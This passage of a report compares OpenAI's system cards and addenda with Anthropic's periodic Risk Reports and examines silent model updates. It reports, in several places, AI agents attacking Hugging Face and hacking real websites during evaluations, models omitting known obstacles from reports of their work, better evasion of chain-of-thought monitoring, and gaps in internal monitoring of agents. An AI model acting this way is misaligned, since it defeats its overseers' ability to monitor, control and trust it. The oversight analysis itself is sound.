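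The same day, OpenAI updated the corresponding section of the GPT-5.4 card. GPT-5.4 Thinking had done substantially worse than GPT-5 Thinking on two groups of tests, one on how models use information from memory and one on misaligned behaviour by agents. The whole decline in the second group came from a set called Anti-Scheming. OpenAI examined the failures and attributed much of the decline to graders that disagreed with the monitor. It then said it would leave the Memory and Anti-Scheming tests out of future cards until it had repaired them. This may well be justified, since faulty tests mislead people, but the removed tests had shown the largest declines, and readers have to trust OpenAI to bring them back.

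OpenAI handled the replacement of its jailbreak test better. Before GPT-5.4, it switched to a harder test in which the attacker adapts over several messages. It also ran GPT-5.1 Thinking and GPT-5.2 Thinking on the new test, so readers could still compare three generations.

The GPT-6 Astra card of 3 September 2026 has a change log. According to the log, on 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's results on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, because it had misconfigured the earlier runs. OpenAI also removed a chart that it considered confusing and noted that it had updated some of the alignment tests. The log is more informative than the one in xAI's Grok 4.6 card because it identifies the HealthBench error.

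Outsiders who use automated tools to monitor these pages have trouble telling such corrections from routine edits. ConductAtlas (2026) keeps timestamped versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 card page and detected a revision on 4 September 2026 in which OpenAI had swapped some navigation links to other publications. A dated log kept by the developer avoids such false alarms, as long as it records every substantive edit.

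### The GPT-6 addenda

OpenAI documented the GPT-6 generation in several formats within eleven weeks. The table lists seven of the documents.

| Date (2026) | Document | Format |
|---|---|---|
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra System Card | Full card |
| 22 September | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | Appendix to the Astra card |
| 7 October | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna: October 2026 update | Separate update |
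| 26 October | GPT-6.1 Terra | Addendum to the Astra card |
| 29 October | GPT-6 Luna | Addendum to "GPT-6 Luna System Card" |
| 30 October | GPT-Rosalind-6 | Addendum, with no parent card in its title |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 System Card | Full card |

Finding the right document takes some care. OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and Luna on 22 September and described them in an appendix to another model's system card, which it had published 19 days earlier. The title of the 29 October addendum refers to a "GPT-6 Luna System Card", which could mean that appendix or the October update. Luna had three safety documents in 37 days, so people who found only the first would have been two versions behind.

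*GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) appeared on 7 October, the day OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 to ChatGPT users worldwide. Although the rollout introduced no newly named model, OpenAI published test results for it. By contrast, OpenAI published only a release note for an April 2025 update to an existing model.

The addenda have also grown. The GPT-5.1 addendum had three short sets of tests, while the October update and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, each have more than 20 headings. Both cover disallowed content, teenage users, images, jailbreaks, prompt injection, health, mental health and factual errors. They also cover alignment, including whether the model obeys warnings and whether it deceives users. In one test, OpenAI gives Terra difficult hacking problems and checks whether it avoids a honeypot, a tempting target set up as a trap.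 Many of these tests repeat ones in the Astra card, so readers can compare the models section by section. Both documents also include MentalHealthBench, which isn't listed in the original Astra card's contents.

OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) covers a model for life science research. The addendum concentrates on useful skills such as medicinal chemistry and on biological risks, with tests of how a coronavirus enters cells and how viruses and bacteria evolve together. For a specialist model, this makes more sense than repeating every test of everyday conversation. But it also means that the contents of addenda can vary widely, so readers can't tell from the word "addendum" which tests to expect.

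GPT-6.1 Terra is the hardest case for the addendum format. OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity, the higher of the two thresholds (Help Net Security, *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold*, 2026). A model can reach that level by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI kept the protections it had built for Astra. It reported that GPT-6.1 Terra resisted prompt injection well and was more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within the scope of its task. On prompts that tend to cause errors, the error rate at low reasoning effort fell from 53.6% to 16.7%.

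Reusing Astra's safeguards on Terra is reasonable if they work equally well there, but whether they are adequate also depends on who uses the model and how much. OpenAI offered Terra to all paying ChatGPT users on four kinds of plan and to developers, at one-tenth of Astra's price per token. An attacker with a fixed budget could therefore make roughly ten times as many attempts, and a filter that misses one harmful request in a thousand could let through ten times as many. An addendum should address the changes in price and access as well as the change in the model.

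Three weeks later OpenAI went back to a full card for GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, whose changes would have been hard to describe as "largely the same". OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections on safeguards, internal use and threat modelling (how attackers might exploit the models). According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rated the new Astra High in AI self-improvement, a first for a model it had released externally. Both models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work, and OpenAI adjusted their refusals after observing weaker resistance to jailbreaks. In some tests GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring.

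### Who decides that a document is due

OpenAI itself decides whether a change needs a full card, an addendum or only a release note. It published no card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025 because it did not consider it a frontier model. It released GPT-4.1 and two smaller versions only through the API. BGR's *OpenAI Launches New GPT-4.1 Models* reports that in the same announcement OpenAI said it would shut down GPT-4.5 Preview on 14 July, because GPT-4.1 offered similar or better performance on many key capabilities at much lower cost.

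OpenAI published a safety report for GPT-4.5, but developers who followed its advice to switch to GPT-4.1 moved to a model without one. According to *OpenAI Just Released GPT-4.1 Without a Safety Report*, a critical commentary from Daily AI Bites, OpenAI's report found that GPT-4.5 was especially good at persuading another AI to give it money.

OpenAI's reasoning is somewhat convincing for severe risks, since a new study of bioweapons may add little if a model is less capable than one the company has already tested. The reasoning is much weaker for jailbreaks or harmful content, because a model can become less safe in these respects without becoming more capable. A document like the four-page GPT-5.1 addendum would have covered both, and OpenAI was able to publish one seven months later.

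The Preparedness Framework, whose current version also dates from April 2025, covers every new frontier model. It covers an existing model if OpenAI changes the conditions of deployment so much that the earlier assessment no longer reasonably applies, and an incremental update only if it brings an unexpectedly large increase in capability. OpenAI has to test an update to find out whether there has been such an increase. It relies on automated tests, which it can run often enough to keep pace with frequent updates, and adds slower studies by experts where they seem necessary. The rule for incremental updates therefore depends on how well the automated tests detect increases in capability. The framework also concerns severe harm, so an update like the sycophantic GPT-4o could pass.

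In the framework, OpenAI promises public results for major deployments, but it also decides which deployments are major. Risk level alone doesn't determine whether a model gets a system card or an addendum. GPT-5.3 Instant, which came before any Instant model was rated High, has a document titled "system card", while GPT-6.1 Terra, rated Critical, has an addendum.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI now gave staff and outside groups days, rather than months, to test its most powerful models. It also reported that some tests had used earlier checkpoints rather than the released versions. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its process more efficient and that the checkpoints were essentially the same as the final models.

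OpenAI's reply is plausible for fixed-prompt tests, but automation can't shorten the time an expert needs to find an unfamiliar way to misuse a model. The GPT-5.1 addendum refers to near-final checkpoints, which shows that the second practice continued for at least seven months. For GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, OpenAI specified "final checkpoints" in the parts on severe risks. Any developer could make this small change in wording to remove one reason for doubt.

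*Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) describes stricter internal reviews at OpenAI. The company strengthened its requirements for training, testing and deployment after its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before external release. OpenAI wrote that its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions and that a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. It acknowledged that the requirements slow its releases, and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Slower releases would also leave more time to write a full system card.

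### How small changes add up

An addendum makes a single change easy to see because OpenAI tests the new model alongside its predecessor. But many small declines can add up to a large one without any document reporting a significant regression. Suppose a model passes 95% of a 500-prompt test. At that sample size, two models' scores can differ by about 2.7 percentage points through chance alone. If each of five updates lowers the score by 2.5 points, the score falls from 95% to 82.5%, yet OpenAI could truthfully report after each update that it found no statistically significant difference.

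In OpenAI's monitorability results, GPT-5.4 Thinking did slightly better than its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.2 Thinking, but somewhat worse than GPT-5 Thinking, the first model in the series. If OpenAI had compared it only with GPT-5.2 Thinking, the results would have shown an improvement.

Readers can't reliably make such long comparisons themselves. OpenAI warned in August 2026 that changes to its policies, graders and datasets make scores from earlier cards generally not comparable with new ones. It also takes the figures for older models from their latest versions, which may differ from the versions it tested at launch. Measuring drift over a whole chain requires running the same test on the first and latest models. OpenAI is best placed to do this because it controls the old versions, and it would take little extra work to add one more column to a table.

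Inherited safeguards are harder to check this way because OpenAI often gives them no score. A filter designed around GPT-5's behaviour might work less well on a model that writes differently or uses new tools, and OpenAI could still truthfully say that the filter is in place. OpenAI could report how many harmful answers the complete system lets through, but its published tests of disallowed content mostly measure the model without the safeguards.

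No rule in the Preparedness Framework limits how many updates can rely on one full card. Its triggers concern capability and the conditions of deployment, so a long series of modest updates might never meet them. In practice, new flagship models have received new full cards. OpenAI published those for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 only 75 days apart, which left little time for drift. That interval depended on its product plans, however, and a model that sells well for two years could accumulate a dozen addenda. OpenAI could set a limit by promising a full reassessment after a certain number of updates, or whenever a score falls a certain amount below its value in the last full card. It could also reassess its models on fixed dates regardless of launches, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports.

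## Anthropic's system cards and periodic Risk Reports

Since February 2026 Anthropic has published, alongside its system cards, Risk Reports that assess catastrophic risk across all its public models and some that only its own staff use. A Risk Report gives a single account as of one date, whereas readers of OpenAI's addenda have to piece together the state of a product line from a series of launch documents. But Risk Reports come out only every three to six months. Anthropic launched models on six dates between the first and second reports, so some of its claims about a new model rest on a report written before that model was released.

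### From testing intervals to publication intervals

The schedule comes from Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The first version, from September 2023, required Anthropic to test its models for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold rise in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and also every three months. Effective compute combines the computing power used for training with the efficiency of the training methods, so tripling both raises it ninefold. The three-month tests covered improvements from fine-tuning and new tools, which can make a model more capable without another large training run.

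In October 2024 Anthropic kept the fourfold trigger but replaced the three-month interval with six months of accumulated improvements after the main training run. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had "forced teams to prioritize conducting frequent evaluations" over broader tests and better methods. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says it had also recently finished one round of tests three days late because its teams were still refining their elicitation, the work of getting a model to show everything it can do. It chose six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation".

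The change also brought the two triggers closer together in time. Anthropic estimated in 2024 that the computing power used for frontier models had been growing about 4.2-fold a year and training efficiency about 2.8-fold. At those rates, effective compute quadruples in six to seven months. The three-month deadline would usually have come well before the compute trigger, while a six-month deadline comes at about the same time.

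With version 3.0, in February 2026, Anthropic dropped the compute trigger and applied the interval to publication, so it now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. In its post on the change, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its capability thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. An extensive laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, especially because "more powerful models are available" by the time such studies end.

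A periodic report can include the result of such a study whenever it arrives, while the result fits neither the old model's system card nor the new one's. Anthropic still has to argue that a finding about an older model applies to its current models.

### How version 3 divides the work

Under version 3.0, a Risk Report covers every model that is public when the report appears. It also covers any internal model that Anthropic judges to pose significant risks beyond those of the public models, and always includes models it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. For each model, Anthropic must present evidence about capabilities and behaviour, describe the safeguards and assess the remaining risk. It must also explain why it thinks the benefits justify that risk.

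Anthropic must also report where its safeguards departed from the description in the previous Risk Report, and whether its past decisions to use new models internally still seem reasonable. This kind of information, such as a safeguard failure from six months earlier, doesn't fit naturally in a system card.

If Anthropic releases a public model between Risk Reports that is "significantly more capable than any of the models covered" in the latest one, the policy requires it to discuss how the model changes that report's analysis, either in the system card or elsewhere. Otherwise, the policy requires no new discussion at launch. The model still gets a system card with its own test results, and the next Risk Report, which may come almost six months later, must cover the model if it is still public by then. The policy does not define "significantly", and Anthropic decides which models qualify.

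Anthropic revised this rule in May 2026 with version 3.3. As worded in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, the rule compares a new model with every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, whether in a Risk Report, a system card or another document. For example, a Risk Report might cover model A, after which Anthropic launches a much stronger model B with a risk analysis in its system card. A month later it launches model C, which is only slightly stronger than B. Anthropic would have had to discuss C under the old rule because C is much stronger than A, but it no longer has to because it has already analysed B. This avoids repetition, but a few paragraphs in a system card may now be enough to set the baseline for later models, as a full Risk Report does.

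Version 3.4 also introduced a coverage date, which may be up to 30 days before publication. A Risk Report must cover the models that are public on that date, and Anthropic doesn't guarantee that it will include anything later. The company said it wanted Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay useful for several months, which was difficult if staff had to add recent changes at short notice.

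The new rule affected the next report, which Anthropic published on 14 August 2026 with a coverage date of 15 July. Version 3.0 would have required that report to cover Claude Opus 5, which had been public for three weeks. Under the new rule it did not have to, because the model launched on 24 July, after the coverage date.

### Sabotage reports as an intermediate form

Anthropic tried this kind of analysis before it set a schedule. It calls its Safeguards Report of May 2025 a "proto-Risk Report". In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) then assessed whether models deployed in the summer of 2025 might autonomously take harmful actions that contribute to a catastrophe. For example, a model that Anthropic uses for research could weaken its successors' safety training. They concluded that the risk was very low but not fully negligible.

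The pilot also shows how long a careful review takes. Anthropic (2025) based it mainly on evidence up to 20 August and sent the draft to an internal team and to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities. Both could read the passages that Anthropic removed from the public version. The report appeared on 28 October, 69 days after the cut-off. By then, Anthropic had launched Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

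When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5. Its policy at the time required a written argument about misalignment (the risk that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend) once a model could automate the work of an entry-level researcher. Anthropic judged that neither Opus 4.5 nor its successor, Opus 4.6, had reached that threshold, but it decided to write the argument anyway because confidently ruling the threshold out required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like".

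The first report under this promise appeared on 10 February 2026, five days after the launch of Opus 4.6. It had 53 pages, according to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026). Anthropic disclosed that Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had knowingly given small amounts of help with chemical weapons in some tests where they operated a computer, as Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026) reported. Anthropic still considered the risk from the model's own actions to be low. The report made an argument about overall risk, as a Risk Report does, but it was tied to the launch of a particular model, as a system card is.

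The table lists the pilot and the documents that followed it.

| Published | Document | Occasion | Models covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | Pilot sabotage report | Trial of the format | Models deployed in summer 2025 |
| 10 February 2026 | Sabotage report, 53 pages | Launch of Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| 24 February 2026 | First Risk Report, 104 pages | Schedule | All public models, of which Opus 4.6 was the most capable |
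| 7 April 2026 | Alignment Risk Update | Release of Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos Preview |
| 14 August 2026 | Second Risk Report, 186 pages | Schedule | Public models as of 15 July and two internal models |

The April document is an example of the rule for unusually capable models. Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview 42 days after the first Risk Report, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) described a "striking leap" in the model's benchmark scores. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) came out the same day, so readers did not have to wait until August for an analysis of the strongest model.

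### The Risk Reports of February and August 2026

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the first of the series, assessed sabotage, automated research and two kinds of chemical and biological weapons: known ones, which people with basic scientific training might build with a model's help, and new ones that could do far more damage. The policy did not require an outside review of this report. Anthropic has to commission one only if the report both covers a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress and has had so much removed from its public version that outsiders can't judge its conclusions.

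METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless examines the claim that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, automating research. METR had access to unpublished material and concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. This does not mean that the risk was high. A system card is seldom open to this kind of disagreement because it consists mostly of test results, while a Risk Report contains an argument that reviewers can reject.

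In August, Anthropic raised its risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents (Axios, *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026). One of its evaluations had unintentionally given models open internet access in 141,006 runs, and in three incidents the models had hacked real websites. Anthropic only noticed during a later review, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. It also seemed less confident about its rating for automated research, where its best task-based tests had saturated, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

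The report's most serious disclosure concerned an old safeguard, the classifiers Anthropic uses to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, they did not run on its contractors' 133 million conversations with the models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). As a result, Anthropic retroactively changed its February rating for known chemical and biological weapons from "very low" to "low".

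Anthropic launched at least five models during those eleven months. It hadn't noticed the gap, so neither the models' system cards nor the first Risk Report could have disclosed it. A periodic report therefore does not guarantee that a developer finds its mistakes. But the duty to review past safeguards gave Anthropic an obvious place to report this one, which it did about four months after the gap had closed.

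### Which claims rest on which document

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model, launched on 1 September 2026, 18 days after the second Risk Report. Their system card shows how system cards and Risk Reports complement each other.

The evidence for the claims about hacking is in the system card, and the Risk Report does not replace it. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any model it had released. It matched or beat Mythos 5 across the internal tests and did substantially better than Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card. The Risk Report could not have contained these results, and it does not treat cyberattacks as one of its main threats. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) summarises those threats as misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research, and chemical and biological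 weapons.

The alignment rating rests on both documents. Anthropic had new evidence about this model, including outside tests by METR that it considered consistent with its own assessment. But it rated the risk as "low rather than very low" because of its increased uncertainty after the cybersecurity incidents, the same reason it had given in the August Risk Report. The card gives the rating, but most of the reasoning is in the Risk Report.

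That reasoning concerned earlier models. Anthropic warned in its February report that alignment depends heavily on the details of fine-tuning, so its assessment "does not trivially extend to similar subsequent models" (quoted in thezvi, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). Anthropic therefore needed to run the new tests in the September card, even though the Risk Report was less than three weeks old.

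A Risk Report can also make an older card out of date. In the card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, launched on 9 June, Anthropic gave the alignment risk as "low" in the summary but "very low" in the body. It corrected the summary to "very low" on 25 June (Anthropic, 2026). Seven weeks later, in the August Risk Report, Anthropic raised the rating for its current models to "low". Mythos 5 had not changed, but Anthropic had learned more about its own evaluations.

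### Models used only inside Anthropic

Developers usually don't write a system card for a model they never release, but such a model can still cause harm. Employees may give it access to code, training data and safety research, often before anyone has much experience with it. In the August report, Anthropic described two such models. Model 1 was broadly similar to Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, and Anthropic did not expect to deploy it widely. Model 2 was somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, and Anthropic planned to keep it for internal use.

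The report included test results for Model 2. One test, CoBench, uses problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved and measures how often a model finds the root cause. Model 2 found it in 62.8% of cases, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Anthropic thought a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. The comparison understates Mythos Preview's ability, because Anthropic had removed the tasks that this model solved reliably. But the scores give outsiders some idea of what an unreleased model can do for AI research.

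Anthropic also said that it now reviews the risks of such models before deploying them internally. It initially gave Model 2 to a limited set of users in areas with better controls. The review is much shorter than the one before a public launch and consists mostly of discussions among senior people. Its evidence comes mostly or entirely from older checkpoints, which was also a weakness of OpenAI's early addenda.

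Once staff are using a model, Anthropic has other models monitor it. In the most common coding tools, Claude Opus 4.8 checks a 25% sample of the exchanges in which the model might take an action with real consequences. After further filtering, researchers read about 50 records of agents' work each week. thezvi objected that Anthropic does not monitor steps in which the model uses no tools, because a model could learn to plan in those steps. A METR staff member who searched for weaknesses found several new ones, though none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about. Anthropic can change this monitoring at any time without launching a model, so a periodic report is a better place to describe it than a system card.

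Anthropic's duty to document internal models between reports has narrowed. Under version 3.0 of its policy, it had to publish a discussion within 30 days of deciding that an internal model posed significant extra risks in any category the policy covered. In version 3.4, the 30-day rule applies only to risks from misalignment and automated research, and only if they significantly exceed those of every model Anthropic has already analysed publicly. Model 2 was a smaller step beyond Mythos 5 than Mythos Preview had been beyond Opus 4.6, so Anthropic could reasonably have decided that the rule did not apply. It could then wait until the scheduled report to disclose that it had a model stronger than any it sold.

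### The dispute over the schedule

Supporters of Risk Reports argue that launches are a bad time for careful analysis, and Anthropic's experience with rushed tests in 2024 supports this. Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3, also thinks a Risk Report is more likely to be honest and complete because it can't block a launch, whatever it concludes. Under the earlier policy, Anthropic had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could have forced the company to add very expensive safeguards or even pause development.

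In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, written for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund largely accept this reasoning. They first reacted negatively to the new version, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause if it could not keep risks acceptably low, but became more positive after a closer look. They welcomed the coverage of internal models, since a model can be dangerous before its release, and valued the explanations of why Anthropic decided to proceed. They knew of no other frontier developer that provided these explanations in a structured way, though they thought the contents broadly matched the quarterly summaries that California's SB 53 requires.

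Their main reservation is that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to remove from the public version. They suggested that Anthropic could help outside reviewers establish themselves by committing to work with them. They also thought it could require its board to approve deploying models above a certain capability level.

Zvi Mowshowitz was more critical of version 3.0. He asked how Anthropic could assess capabilities on a schedule that did not match its releases, and wrote that three to six months "is a lot when model releases are every 2 months". Anthropic's releases have since become more frequent. He objected even more strongly to the lack of a gate before deployment. Anthropic only has to make what it considers a strong argument, and its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy can normally decide to go ahead. He expected outside reviews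 to come too late to affect those decisions.

He softened the first objection once he realised that Anthropic would still publish system cards and would explain how a much stronger model changed the last report. The important question then was whether other internal checks could stop a bad launch. In August he wrote that his initial scepticism about the reports had been wrong, because Anthropic had revealed alarming facts that it did not have to disclose.

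The August report is good evidence for Karnofsky's view that a document without the power to block anything can be candid. It doesn't prove that the lack of blocking power caused the candour, because Anthropic also made unflattering disclosures in its February sabotage report, which it wrote for a particular launch. The August report's conclusions did not reassure Mowshowitz, who thought several of its safety arguments were weaker than he had expected and was inclined to rate the misalignment risk as "medium".

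His objection about the missing gate still stands. Anthropic reported in August that one of its main risks had increased, and Axios noted that the company was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic did restrict the use of Model 2 at first, but it did so through the separate review before internal deployment, and the Risk Report disclosed the decision afterwards. The report could still influence later launches, for example if staff or regulators use it to demand better safeguards, but that is slower and less certain than a rule that holds back a model until someone has approved the analysis.

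Outside review could make the reports more persuasive, but it is slow relative to Anthropic's launches. Since April 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from the company's board, has been able to request an outside review. It did not request one for the August report, and thezvi urged it to request one for the next. Under the policy, reviewers receive a report within a week of the board and the trust receiving it, and Anthropic asks them to comment within 30 days. If reviewers had received the August report on the day it was published, their comments would have been due on 13 September, 12 days after the launch of Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic says it will try to have future reviews finished before the board and the trust see a report, and may later require this.

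## Whether outsiders can match a system card to the model being served

Anyone who relies on a system card assumes that it describes the model they are using. Developers of closed models keep the weights on their own servers, so outsiders have only a model name, the developer's documents and the model's answers. Some researchers have checked whether the documents link each safety test to a version that users can call. Others have compared a model's answers over time to see whether it changed.

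### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) was an early and widely discussed comparison of model snapshots. The researchers put the same questions to the March 2023 and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all of which OpenAI offered through its API. The table gives some of the results.

| Test | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
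|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Answers sensitive questions it should refuse | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| Answers the same questions with a jailbreak | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| Writes code that passes tests as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
| Writes code that passes tests once surrounding text is gone | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

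Between March and June, GPT-4 became much harder to jailbreak, while GPT-3.5 still answered almost every jailbreak prompt. GPT-4 also gave opinions much less often, answering 97.6% of survey questions in March and 22.1% in June. OpenAI had published the GPT-4 system card in March, so by June its readers would have had an outdated idea of how often the model refused.

In their reply, *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor base their argument on the distinction between capability and behaviour. Models acquire capabilities in pre-training, which takes months for the largest models. Fine-tuning comes afterwards, costs far less and happens regularly. It strongly affects which capabilities a model displays in response to a particular prompt.

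Much of the dispute was about the prime number test. The study originally used 500 numbers, all of them prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. Narayanan and Kapoor added 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June. They concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task.

The figures in the table come from a later edition, in which Chen and colleagues added composite numbers and the March version still did much better. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded composites with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, a range in which about 95% of composites have such a factor. The March version wrote out some of the steps before it answered and apparently identified many of these easy cases. The June version did not follow the instruction to reason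 step by step, and its answers averaged four characters, down from 638 in March.

This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction, since GPT-4 may have kept the ability but stopped using it. Users still got worse answers to the same prompt, though, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged that the effect on users can be very similar to that of a lost ability. System cards also report how a model behaves under particular prompts, so their results can go out of date even if the model's capabilities stay the same.

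Any such comparison also depends on how much an unchanged model's answers vary. When Chen and colleagues ran the survey twice on the same version of GPT-3.5, 2.8% of the answers differed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% differed, clearly more than chance. Few researchers check for this variation. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, criticises earlier studies of deployed models because none states the smallest change it could have detected.

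*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compares API tests from early October 2025 with another team's results from mid-August. GPT-5's balance of good and bad behaviour in conversations had reversed, while GPT-4o's results were roughly the same both times. GPT-4o's stability makes it less likely that differences between the teams' methods caused GPT-5's reversal, but doesn't rule it out. The comparison also doesn't show what OpenAI had changed, if anything.

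### The Silent Updates Scorecard

In 2023 OpenAI labelled the two snapshots, so the researchers at least knew they were testing different versions. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, examines how much developers generally disclose. It covers nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Its 29 questions, worth up to 37 points in total, concern version names, changelogs, differences between chatbot and API, retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring.

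A single rater scored all nine companies from public documents, archived pages and ordinary API access, and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified the scores but did not rescore the companies, so it is unknown how closely two raters would agree. Much of the evidence dates from about May 2026, before OpenAI's GPT-6 models and their addenda.

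The companies averaged 16.4 points, or 44% of the maximum. OpenAI got the most, 23, and Meta the fewest, 8. Cohere got 22, but its percentage was slightly higher than OpenAI's because the two questions about chatbots did not apply to it. The individual answers are more useful than these totals, which are a poor measure of whether a system card matches a model because companies also earn points for long retirement notices or for letting developers set a random seed.

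| What the developer provides | Number of companies |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| A changelog | 8 of 9 |
| A changelog that describes behaviour changes in existing models | 4 of 9 or 3 of 9 |
| A changelog that flags safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
| A central list of the snapshots that aliases point to | 2 of 9 |
| The exact snapshot behind the chatbot | 0 of 7 |
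| A safety evaluation that names a fixed snapshot users can call | 1 of 9 |
| A usage policy tied to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| A way to verify that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |
| Terms of service that permit benchmarking | 3 of 9 |

The third row has two figures because Abraham and Bucknall write four in words but three in the score beside it. Either way, fewer than half of the companies describe how an existing model's behaviour has changed, although almost all announce new models and prices.

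According to Abraham and Bucknall, the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader rating of major developers by Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, similarly found that disclosure after deployment was one of the industry's weakest areas.

The zero for verification depends partly on how strict the standard is. In the scoring guide, Abraham and Bucknall ask whether an outsider can use public information to connect an API model to a published evaluation. Anthropic comes close to meeting that standard. In their analysis, they also ask for evidence that the weights, system prompt and filters behind the API are the ones the developer tested. No developer of a large closed model could easily meet this stricter standard today. Cryptographers have designed ways for a server to prove that it ran a particular model, but *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) cites a case in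 which one proof took 41 minutes for a model with only 68 million parameters.

Abraham and Bucknall measured only what outsiders could see, so a low score doesn't mean that a company tests its models badly or misleads anyone. Meta's result may be partly due to restricted access to its API during the study.

### Other companies' servers and contracts

Many customers use a model through another company's servers, where it may behave differently. Abraham and Bucknall assessed seven such hosts against four extra criteria: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate. Fireworks met two of the criteria, and the other six hosts each met three.

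Azure applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have, so a safety result from one may not hold for the other. Together AI and Groq both serve OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b. Together AI discloses the numerical precision at which it runs the model, which can affect the answers, but none of the other six hosts does. Abraham and Bucknall reasonably conclude that the others could publish it too.

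A model can also remain available on another platform after its developer retires it. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. Cohere's `command-r-03-2024` stayed on Bedrock for about eleven months after Cohere retired it.

Outsiders who want to test models may face contractual limits. Cohere's terms explicitly prohibit benchmarking. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI restrict the use of their services to develop competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think the language of these restrictions could extend to benchmarking. In July 2025 Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to its API under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. A dispute between two direct competitors is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat an academic, but the risk of losing access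 may still deter a small research group. Abraham and Bucknall recommend legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest.

### Tracing a model by its name

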